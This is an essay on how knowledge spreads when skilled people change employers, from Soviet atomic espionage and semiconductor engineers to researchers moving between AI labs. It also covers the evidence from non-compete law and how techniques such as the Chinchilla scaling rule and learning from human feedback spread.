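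Hiroshima did much more than detailed intelligence to persuade Soviet leaders to build a bomb. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report explaining that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Nobody acted on it at first, because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick and German troops were approaching the capital. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but he did not make the bomb the country's highest priority until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By then the end of the war had freed people and money, but Hiroshima had also removed any doubt that a bomb would work.

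Other countries drew similar lessons. Many people in France had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. The French government committed to a weapons programme two years later. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build one. Such news spreads without anyone changing jobs or betraying a secret, so even if a country kept all its scientists at home, its first public test would still show others that a country with its resources could build a bomb.

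Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb in which an atomic explosion would heat hydrogen fuel until it fused. American physicists found by 1950 that this design would not work. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that Soviet scientists kept trying to make a version of it work until early 1954. Fuchs had also told them about using radiation to compress the fuel, which later proved essential, but they did not understand its importance.

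Soviet scientists meanwhile designed a different and more limited hydrogen bomb, which they tested in 1953. The United States had already exploded a much more powerful one in 1952, but Soviet intelligence learned little about it. Another American test, in the Pacific in March 1954, left debris that Soviet aircraft could collect. The debris confirmed that the Americans had a powerful hydrogen bomb, but Soviet scientists did not work out the design from it. Holloway thinks that news of this test prompted them to find the method themselves. They tested their own version in November 1955.

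## 1957 to 2020: how much knowledge moved when engineers changed firms

In September 1957 eight scientists and engineers resigned together from Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in Mountain View, California. William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, had recruited them to make silicon transistors. They found him very hard to work for, and he had moved much of the laboratory's effort to a different device. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a New York company, put up about $1.4 million for the eight to start their own firm, Fairchild Semiconductor.

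The new firm delivered its first silicon transistors, a batch of 100 for IBM, in 1958. The next year one of the eight, Jean Hoerni, devised a way to protect the surface of a chip with a layer of oxide. Another, Robert Noyce, used this method to design an integrated circuit that factories could mass-produce. Shockley's laboratory never made a profit, and its owner sold it in 1960.

The eight took with them a working knowledge of diffusion, in which hot gas carries impurities into silicon. Shockley had brought this method from Bell Laboratories, which also taught it to companies that licensed its transistor patents. Fairchild could therefore have learned much of it by buying a licence, but hiring the eight gave it a team that had already practised the method together for more than a year.

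Fairchild soon lost people in the same way. Its general manager, Edward Baldwin, left in 1959 with several colleagues to start a competitor, and Fairchild sued. Noyce and Gordon Moore, also one of the eight, left in 1968 to found Intel. These departures are famous because the new firms did well, so they are a poor guide to how much knowledge moved in an ordinary job change. Economists tried to measure that, first by asking executives and later by following inventors through patent records.

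### How soon rivals found out

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, reported data from 100 American firms. Rivals usually knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally had details of how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Development could easily take longer than 18 months, so rivals often heard of a project before there was a product on sale to take apart. Mansfield mentioned several possible channels, including suppliers, customers, and engineers who changed jobs or talked to friends at other firms, but he did not estimate how much information passed through each.

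A larger survey, run from Yale, compared the channels. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, questioned 650 research managers in 130 American industries. The managers rated seven ways of learning about a competitor's new technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Their average ratings were:

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
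|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Hiring came out as a middling way to gain technical knowledge, about as useful as reading journals and going to conferences. It compared better with other methods for learning about processes than about products, probably because a competitor can buy a product and take it apart but can rarely inspect a factory.

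Ratings differed widely between industries. Even without the highest and lowest fifth of industries, ratings of hiring as a way to learn about processes ranged from 2.7 to 5.0, a wider range than for any other channel. Levin and colleagues sorted the industries into groups with similar answers. In one group of 43 industries, hiring was rated the best way to learn about a new process, with an average of 5.1, and conversation came second at 4.8. In another group of 19, hiring scored only 2.4.

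These ratings are opinions, and the managers may have understood the scale differently. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded shares, which excluded most start-ups, and start-ups often begin with former staff of other firms. The channels also overlap. A manager who credits the firm's own research may be describing a project that moved quickly because a newly hired engineer knew which approaches had failed.

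The same survey asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation. For a major new process without a patent, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of the 129 industries with usable replies, and a year or less in only 22. Together with Mansfield's figures, this suggests that rivals often knew how a process worked well before they could run it themselves. The estimates include whatever rivals learned by hiring, so we cannot tell from them how much longer copying would have taken without that hiring.

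*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to time the spread of ideas. The most common delay before one firm cited another firm's technology was 4.8 years, compared with 3.3 years for that firm's scientific papers. These delays include the time the citing firm spent on its own invention, so they are longer than the time it took for news to reach it.

### Following inventors through their patents

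A patent lists the earlier patents that bear on it. If a company hires an inventor from another company and then cites that company's patents more often, the inventor may have brought the ideas along. Patents also name their inventors and owners, so a researcher can reconstruct thousands of job changes without personnel files.

Patent citations are an imperfect record of how knowledge moved, however. Patent examiners add many of them, and lawyers add others to avoid disputes, so an inventor may never have read a patent that hers cites. Some of the most valuable knowledge, such as which experiments failed, never appears in a patent. Patents are also public, so when a recruit's new employer uses an idea she patented earlier, she may have supplied the understanding needed to use it, but she has not revealed that the idea exists.

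Almeida and Kogut (1999) used patent citations to study the semiconductor industry in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*. They checked whether later patents that cited an important patent came from its region more often than similar patents that did not cite it, and they traced the careers of patent holders. Citations stayed local in only some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, and more so where engineers often moved between neighbouring firms. This fits the idea that people carried the knowledge, but it could also have spread through the suppliers, investors and bars that Silicon Valley's engineers shared.

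Overseas moves make it easier to tell whether knowledge spread through the engineer or through firms being near each other. Song, Almeida and Wu (*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, 2003) looked for people who had patented semiconductor inventions in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches and kept 28 after discarding the doubtful ones. After moving, these 28 engineers filed 82 patents, which contained 572 citations. For each cited patent, the researchers picked a control patent of about the same date in the same technical class.

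About 8.4 per cent of the cited patents belonged to the engineer's former American employer, compared with 3.5 per cent of the controls, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The engineers also cited patents from their old region slightly more than expected (19.8 per cent against 17.1), but chance could explain this difference. They seem to have taken with them more knowledge of their former employer's work than general knowledge from the region.

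More than nine in ten citations still went to patents that the former employer did not own. The test covered only the engineers' own later patents, so it could not show whether their new colleagues had learned anything. *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a companion paper by the same researchers, found that a move was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less committed to its established lines of research.

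### Does the firm learn, or does the recruit carry on?

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) tried to distinguish between what a firm learns and what its recruit continues to do. They took 3,976 American patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later moved to another company. They paired each one with a patent of the same year and technical class whose inventor did not move. They then counted the hiring company's citations of each patent in each year before and after the move.

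The comparison with earlier years matters because companies tend to recruit people whose work already interests them. Even before the move, the hiring company cited its future recruit's patents almost three times as often as the paired ones. Looking only at the years after a move would credit recruitment with this existing interest. Singh and Agrawal therefore subtracted the change in the paired patents from the change in the recruits' patents, a method economists call difference-in-differences. In citations per patent per year, the raw averages give:

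(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

A fuller calculation, which also allowed for lasting differences between individual patents, gave an increase of 0.0283. This is 202 per cent of the original rate of 0.0140, so citations roughly tripled. *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), the journal version, reports a rise of 219 per cent. The rates themselves are tiny because most companies never cite most patents. At a rate of 0.0396, a company cites any one of its recruit's old patents about once in 25 years.

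Singh and Agrawal then removed the citations that came from the recruit herself. In a more closely matched sample of 2,543 pairs, this cut the increase almost in half. When they also removed citations by people who had worked with her on earlier patents, only about a third of the increase remained. Her share of the citations declined only slightly over the next eight years, although they had expected it to shrink quickly as colleagues picked up her ideas.

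On this evidence, hiring an inventor spreads her ideas to other staff, but almost half of the gain depends on her continuing to build on them herself, which makes her harder to replace. A lagging firm that interviews a leading firm's engineer, or employs her for a few months, might learn much less than one that keeps her for years.

Colleagues can learn a laboratory technique from a recruit, or avoid an approach that failed, without citing the recruit's patents, so Singh and Agrawal's study may underestimate how much they learn. Singh and Agrawal also caution that the hire may not be the reason a company uses an expert's ideas. A company that decides to enter a new field may hire an expert and begin using her ideas at the same time, and it might have used them without her.

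### Émigré chemists

University scientists seem to have spread their knowledge more widely. In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish scholars from universities, and some of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

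The émigrés might have chosen to go to America because their subjects were already growing there. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the fields of all the chemists whom German universities had dismissed, wherever they ended up, because the Nazis had not chosen their victims according to what American industry needed. This version also showed a substantial increase.

Most of the increase came from people new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors already working in them did not become much more productive. These results do not contradict Singh and Agrawal's, because an academic chemist trains students and publishes, which an engineer at a company often cannot do. The émigré results suggest that one person's arrival can matter for decades if that person teaches.

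### How Samsung learned to make memory chips

Samsung decided in 1983 to make DRAM chips, the main type of computer memory, although Korea had little experience with advanced chips. It first recruited Im-Sung Lee, who had worked for General Electric, IBM and Sharp, and with his help hired four other experienced Korean engineers from the United States. Song and colleagues learned from interviews with people in the industry that Korean companies sometimes paid such recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives.

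Many Korean engineers in America did not want to leave, so Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to employ them. Six months after announcing its entry into the business, Samsung had mastered the design and production of a 64-kilobit chip with the laboratory's help. American and Japanese competitors had predicted this would take more than three years. The laboratory then designed a 256-kilobit chip that engineers rated better than the one Samsung had licensed.

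In 1989 Samsung had 36 development team leaders. Fourteen had worked abroad, mostly for American companies, and another fourteen had studied at American universities without working there. The other eight had done neither. By 1994 Samsung had become the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip, and engineers trained in Korea were taking over the senior posts.

Recruitment was only part of Samsung's programme. The company had bought its first memory designs from Micron, an American start-up that needed money, after larger companies refused to sell. The licence came with little know-how and Micron was reluctant to provide more, so Samsung needed the recruits partly to understand the designs. Equipment makers gave Samsung full technical support because it was the first memory producer to buy their newest machines. In 1987 it spent 12.6 per cent of its sales on research.

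When Hyundai, another Korean company, tried to hire two of Samsung's engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the president of Korea to intervene, and both men went back. Some junior engineers still left Samsung and helped its Korean competitors catch up.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song is probably the best-known chip engineer to have joined a rival since then. He worked at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, from 1992 to 2009 and became one of its senior research managers. TSMC owed much to returning engineers, including its founder, Morris Chang, who had been a senior executive at Texas Instruments.

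After leaving TSMC, Liang taught in Taiwan and then at a Korean university with close ties to Samsung. He formally joined Samsung in July 2011, after his two-year non-compete agreement ran out. TSMC sued him that year, alleging that he had passed on trade secrets. In 2014 a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015.

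By then Samsung had already caught up. Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC had usually led Samsung in making chips for outside customers, but Samsung began mass production of its 14-nanometre generation early in 2015, a few months before TSMC's comparable 16-nanometre chips, and won part of the order for Apple's next iPhone processor. Both generations used the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that reduces the current leaking through it when it is switched off. Liang knew the subject well, because his doctoral supervisor at Berkeley, Chenming Hu, had led the group that developed the FinFET.

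TSMC had an expert compare the two companies' chips for its lawsuit. Taiwan's *CommonWealth Magazine* reported in 2015 that the expert had found Samsung's technology growing steadily more like TSMC's from the 45-nanometre to the 28-nanometre generation. This finding supports TSMC's allegation, but Samsung had announced a 32-nanometre process in 2010, a year before Liang formally joined. Either he helped Samsung before joining, as TSMC suspected, or the two companies' technologies were converging for other reasons.

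Samsung had several other advantages. It had developed earlier generations with IBM and other companies, and its huge memory business brought in money to pay for research. Hu's group had published its work on the FinFET more than a decade before, and Intel had been selling chips with FinFETs since 2012, so the design was known to work. Samsung also bought machines from many of the same suppliers as TSMC. Liang may well have saved Samsung from some expensive mistakes, but a company with its money and engineers would probably have reached 14 nanometres within a year or two of TSMC anyway. That is about how long the Yale managers said it took to copy a major process.

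Liang next moved to a much weaker company, SMIC, China's largest maker of chips for outside customers, where he became joint chief executive in October 2017. SMIC was then struggling with the 28-nanometre generation, but it began mass production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. Liang tried to resign in 2020 but ended up staying. In his resignation letter, which leaked that December, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had done work in three years that would take most companies ten or more.

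Measured by production dates, however, Liang did not shorten SMIC's lag behind TSMC. SMIC had started making 28-nanometre chips in 2015, about four years after TSMC, and its 14-nanometre chips also came about four years after TSMC's equivalent.

That comparison is probably unfair to Liang, since SMIC's first 28-nanometre chips used an older and simpler design, while the FinFET was difficult for everybody. In 2018 two other companies behind the leaders, GlobalFoundries of the United States and UMC of Taiwan, stopped trying to develop the newest generations of chips. Without Liang, SMIC might have fallen further behind.

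SMIC had other help too. The Chinese state gave it a lot of money, and in 2015 SMIC had begun to develop its 14-nanometre process with Huawei, Qualcomm and a Belgian research institute. It had also been hiring from TSMC long before Liang arrived. In 2003 TSMC accused SMIC of recruiting more than 100 TSMC employees and obtaining trade secrets through them, and SMIC paid $175 million to settle the case in 2005. A second settlement in 2009 cost it another $200 million and a block of its shares. Yet after all this recruitment, SMIC was still several years behind. Recruits also could not supply the most advanced lithography machines, which only one company makes and which the Dutch government has not allowed SMIC to buy.

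Liang's two moves fit Cohen and Levinthal's theory. Samsung already had most of what it needed when it hired him, and it caught up with TSMC within four years. SMIC had much less, and even with Liang in charge it did well to keep its gap with TSMC from widening.

### When the law kept engineers in place

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872, and its engineers have often changed employers. Annual staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics companies averaged more than 35 per cent in the 1970s, according to AnnaLee Saxenian, whom Singh and Agrawal quote. Other American states have changed their rules at different times, so economists can compare outcomes with and without enforcement.

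Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while replacing several old competition laws. Nobody had lobbied for the change, so it was probably not a response to trends among Michigan's inventors. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track job changes in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Inventors in Michigan became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to those in the other states. The drop was larger for specialists and for people whose skills were mainly useful to one firm.

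Even with an 8 per cent fall, most job changes still happened. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional Disadvantage?*, found that after the law changed, more inventors left Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to do so. The new rule may have made things worse for a Michigan company worried about a rival in California.

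*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) covers every change in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014. When a state made these agreements easier to enforce by an average amount, it had 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the next ten years. Workers in innovative industries changed jobs less, and people started fewer companies. Publicly traded companies invested more, as supporters of non-competes would predict, but still produced fewer inventions.

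*Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?* (Conti, 2014), however, found that companies took on riskier research where courts enforced non-competes more strictly. A company may be more willing to attempt something difficult if its staff cannot take the result elsewhere. This does not contradict the earlier finding, since a state could have fewer inventions overall but a few more that are ambitious.

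Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may bar a former employee from a job at a competitor if she could hardly do it without using her old employer's secrets, even if she never signed a non-compete. In the best-known case, William Redmond, a manager at PepsiCo, accepted a job in 1994 at Quaker Oats, which made the sports drink Gatorade. PepsiCo persuaded the courts that he could not help drawing on its plans for the coming year, and they kept him out of the new job until May 1995.

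Bharadwaj Kannan, Roberto Pinheiro and Harry Turtle studied how companies reacted when their states adopted this doctrine. Between 1977 and 2011, 21 states adopted it and six of them later reversed the decision, according to Penn State's *Policies intended to protect trade secrets may limit late-career wages*. Companies in states that adopted it raised their investment in equipment by 3.5 per cent and their ratio of capital to labour by 5.5 per cent. Young workers started on higher pay, but their wages then grew more slowly.

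The researchers found no significant increase in research spending. ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets* reports that their data covered more than 106,000 company-years. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets and roughly indicates how much growth investors expect, did not improve either. If the doctrine had given companies much longer leads, investors should have valued them more highly.

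Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay followed individual inventors in *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018) and concluded that the inevitable disclosure doctrine made them less innovative. They expected inventors to come across fewer new ideas because fewer people changed jobs, but the data did not support this. Part of the decline seemed to come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. The results also fitted a simpler explanation, that inventors who could not easily move had less reason to impress other employers.

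### Longer leads or slower leaders

None of these studies measured how long followers took to catch up, so any conclusion about leads is indirect. Stricter rules led to fewer job changes and new companies, which should have slowed some followers and prevented others from existing. Stricter rules also seem to have reduced invention at established companies, including some that must have been leaders. A leader gains time only if its followers slow down more than it does, and there is no good estimate of that difference.

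Leading companies can also gain knowledge when employees leave. Corredoira and Rosenkopf's *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (2010) found that semiconductor companies became more likely to cite another firm's patents after losing staff to it. Presumably former colleagues stayed in touch, or the company paid more attention to a competitor where it now knew someone. A company that stopped all departures would lose this source of information.

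State laws are also an imperfect guide because they bind every employer in the state. A company that could keep its own staff while still recruiting from others would stop its knowledge from leaving with them and still gain knowledge from outside. Some of the harm from these laws came from how people respond to having fewer career options. Automated researchers have no careers to protect, so a lab that relied on them might avoid that part of the harm. But if its competitors automated as well, it would have fewer of their researchers to hire.

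## 2012 to 2024: AI labs founded by people who had left other labs

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The three formed a company with no products and auctioned it that December. Google bought it for $44 million, outbidding Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, a young London company. The winners had published their method and Krizhevsky released his code, so Google was mainly paying for the three men.

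Google also bought DeepMind in 2014. Sutskever left Google Brain, the company's own neural-network group, in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Other researchers later left OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta to start their own labs.

### Four new labs

The table shows how long four of these labs took to train a model close to the best of its day. The choice of model for each lab is partly a matter of judgement.

| Lab | Founded | Founders' earlier employers | First model near the frontier | Time taken |
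|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Google Brain, Stripe, universities | GPT-2, February 2019 | 3 years 2 months |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | An unreleased assistant, December 2021 | Under a year |
| Mistral | Spring 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Mistral Large, February 2024 | About 10 months |
| xAI | March 2023 | DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Grok-2, August 2024 | 1 year 5 months |

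OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, but the non-profit received only about $130 million. The lab first worked on robots and video games. Its language models were based on a paper that eight researchers at Google, a competitor, published in June 2017. The paper described the transformer, a neural network in which each word of a passage can draw directly on the others. A small OpenAI team adapted a variant that Google had also published, and released the first GPT model a year after the original paper. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the lab in 2019 and built the computer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

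Anthropic's founders had much more relevant experience. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had measured how language models improve with size. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls Kaplan's work the foundation of Anthropic's strategy. But OpenAI had published that work in January 2020, so the founders' advantage was their experience training large language models.

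Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round. By the end of its first year, it had trained the model described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using roughly 40 per cent as much computation as GPT-3 needed. Anthropic did not offer a model to the public until March 2023.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' 2022 case studies, Ben Cottier estimated that a new team with about $10 million to spend on computing could reproduce GPT-3 if it had around four people with two years' combined experience of training large models. With only $2 million, it could afford few failed runs and would need staff and equipment that only the top three to seven labs had. Anthropic's founders had experience of training large models and could also afford some mistakes.

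Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral, which started with €105 million. Lample and Lacroix had helped build LLaMA, a model that Meta described in detail in February 2023. Mensch said Mistral Large cost less than €20 million to train. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4, which was still somewhat better than Mistral Large, cost more than $100 million.

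Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, staffed xAI with researchers from several labs. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan argue that the founders shared no coherent research programme. However, xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Musk said Grok-2 needed about 20,000 of the best chips then on sale.

OpenAI took the longest, but it had to find out which approach would work. The later labs could read about an approach that had already succeeded, and investors were keen to fund it. Their shorter times are therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the founders brought from their previous labs.

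Some other labs started by people who had left AI labs didn't last as independent competitors. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, also from DeepMind, and raised about $1.5 billion. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff.

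### The authors of the transformer paper

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by August 2023. Most had founded companies by 2024. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in 2019, and Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI in 2021. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and then Essential AI. Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, Jakob Uszkoreit went into drug design, and Illia Polosukhin's company turned to blockchains. Only Łukasz Kaiser went directly to a rival frontier lab, OpenAI, in 2021.

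None of the start-ups founded by the transformer's inventors overtook Google or OpenAI. Inventing it gave them little technical advantage, because anyone could read how it worked and larger companies had far more computers.

Their market value still rose. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, and that he left again for OpenAI in June 2026. Nvidia took on Vaswani's team at about the same time. According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. This judgement and experience are largely tacit knowledge, but the ability to attract colleagues may be valuable to an employer without transferring any technical knowledge.

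### From publication to secrecy

OpenAI's May 2020 paper announcing GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the sources of its training text. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier traced how others caught up. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months but waited about a year to announce it. Meta set out to reproduce GPT-3 and published a model of similar quality after 23 months.

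Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Google and DeepMind already had enough of both, but they lacked the conviction that larger language models would bring such large and predictable gains. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover this, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

Cottier left leaks by staff out of the study because they did not seem to have mattered, so the study is only weak evidence that such leaks were unimportant. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and later said that his new colleagues had begun building larger language models soon after he arrived. GPT-3 then gave this work an extra push within DeepMind. Irving may have brought some of OpenAI's confidence with him, but the timing alone doesn't show that he did.

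OpenAI had already begun to limit what it released. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it released GPT-2 in four stages during 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers in a model) in February to the full version with 1.5 billion in November. It never released GPT-3's weights. Cottier estimated that OpenAI also delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine.

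The clearest break from open publication came on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that ran to nearly 100 pages but left out the model's size, design, training data, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. A month earlier, according to the *Washington Post*, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told his staff that they could publish work only after Google had turned it into products.

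While labs published, a rival could learn a model's design from a paper and needed recruits mainly for their practical experience. Once labs stopped publishing, the rival also needed recruits for their knowledge of the design, which it could otherwise get only by guessing or running its own experiments. The managers in the Yale survey of the 1980s had rated hiring and publications about equally useful, so a lab that could no longer learn from publications would have had good reason to rely more on hiring.

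Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies, however, kept releasing model weights, often with long technical papers. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026) doubts that the closed labs have much "secret sauce", because openly released models are not far behind despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. He concedes that distillation may make the open developers' own methods look better than they are.

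Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that for his safety work, the information he would get from a job inside a frontier lab would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He has unusually good contacts, and he learns some of what the labs no longer publish through conversation. Friends at one company tell him gossip about another, and researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets.

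### The Chinchilla rule

A lab with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Researchers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The amount of computation is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and others at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they said, a lab should use 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many training tokens.

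Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was wrong. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Minimising the loss for a given C showed that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be roughly 3.2 times as large. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave nearly the same answer.

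DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Cottier calculated that the rule cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by about two-thirds.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
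|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind, trained 2020) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2021) | 52 | 400 | 7.7 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Shlegeris writes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the rule before DeepMind published it in March 2022. Some indirect evidence supports this. In 2021 Altman told an online meeting that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use far more computation, which by the formula above means training on far more text. This account of his remarks is second-hand, since The Decoder's *OpenAI* relied on a participant's summary, which the participant later removed at Altman's request. Anthropic's 2021 model also used over four times as many tokens per parameter as GPT-3, though still far fewer than Chinchilla.

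It is unclear how the two labs learned the rule. OpenAI may have discovered it before Anthropic's founders left, in which case they took it with them. Each lab may instead have discovered it separately or heard about it from someone at DeepMind. Separate discovery is quite plausible, because Anthropic employed two of the people who had worked out the 2020 recommendation and OpenAI still had the original experiments. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later traced the error in that recommendation to three technical details, including how the OpenAI team had counted the computation in a model's last layer. A careful team repeating the work could have noticed these details without a leak.

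Everyone else could learn the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter from the paper. It credits Mensch and three other authors with equal contributions, but it had been public for more than a year when he co-founded Mistral, and Meta had already used it as a starting point for LLaMA. Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a small LLaMA-3 model trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

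### Learning from human feedback

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Learning from human feedback corrects this in three steps. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

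The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards one as A's score increases relative to the other. The lab then trains the original model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method together in June 2017, so both labs had the idea from the start. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers who had worked on the method later moved among these two labs and Anthropic. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI for Anthropic. Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and helped lead the project that applied the method to GPT-3. He moved to Anthropic in 2024. Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, became one of the senior researchers behind Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with the method.

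OpenAI also kept publishing. It described how it trained language models on human preferences in 2019 and 2020, and in early 2022 it reported that people preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Anthropic's 2021 paper added a way to reduce the human labour needed, which was to train reward models on about 8 million ready-made pairs before using the lab's own comparisons. These pairs included answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had voted up or down.

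Papers and people both spread this method, but the papers alone would probably have been enough to spread the main idea. Meta, which employed none of the 2017 authors, used human feedback for Llama 2 in 2023 and described the process at length. Researchers changing labs may have mattered more for details that labs seldom publish, such as the instructions for the people making the comparisons. Shlegeris notes that outsiders still know very little about how frontier labs train a model's character.

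A lab could also know the method without using it commercially. Anthropic and DeepMind both had chatbots trained with human feedback by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but neither had put one on general sale. ChatGPT's popularity, which was visible from outside OpenAI, persuaded them and Google to move faster.

### Reasoning before answering

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, whereas earlier models usually began their answer at once. To train a reasoning model, a lab has it write out long attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so the model learns to check its work and to try another approach when it gets stuck. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest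 to make AI do anything for you*, OpenAI concluded that it could improve such models both by using more computation in this stage of training and by giving them more time to work on each question.

Some of the expertise behind o1 came from other labs. Jason Wei had been the lead author of a 2022 Google paper showing that models do better when prompted to write out their reasoning. Noam Brown had built poker programs, most recently at Meta, that planned before they acted. Both joined OpenAI in 2023. Hiring them helped OpenAI, which was already the leader, although both had published their earlier research.

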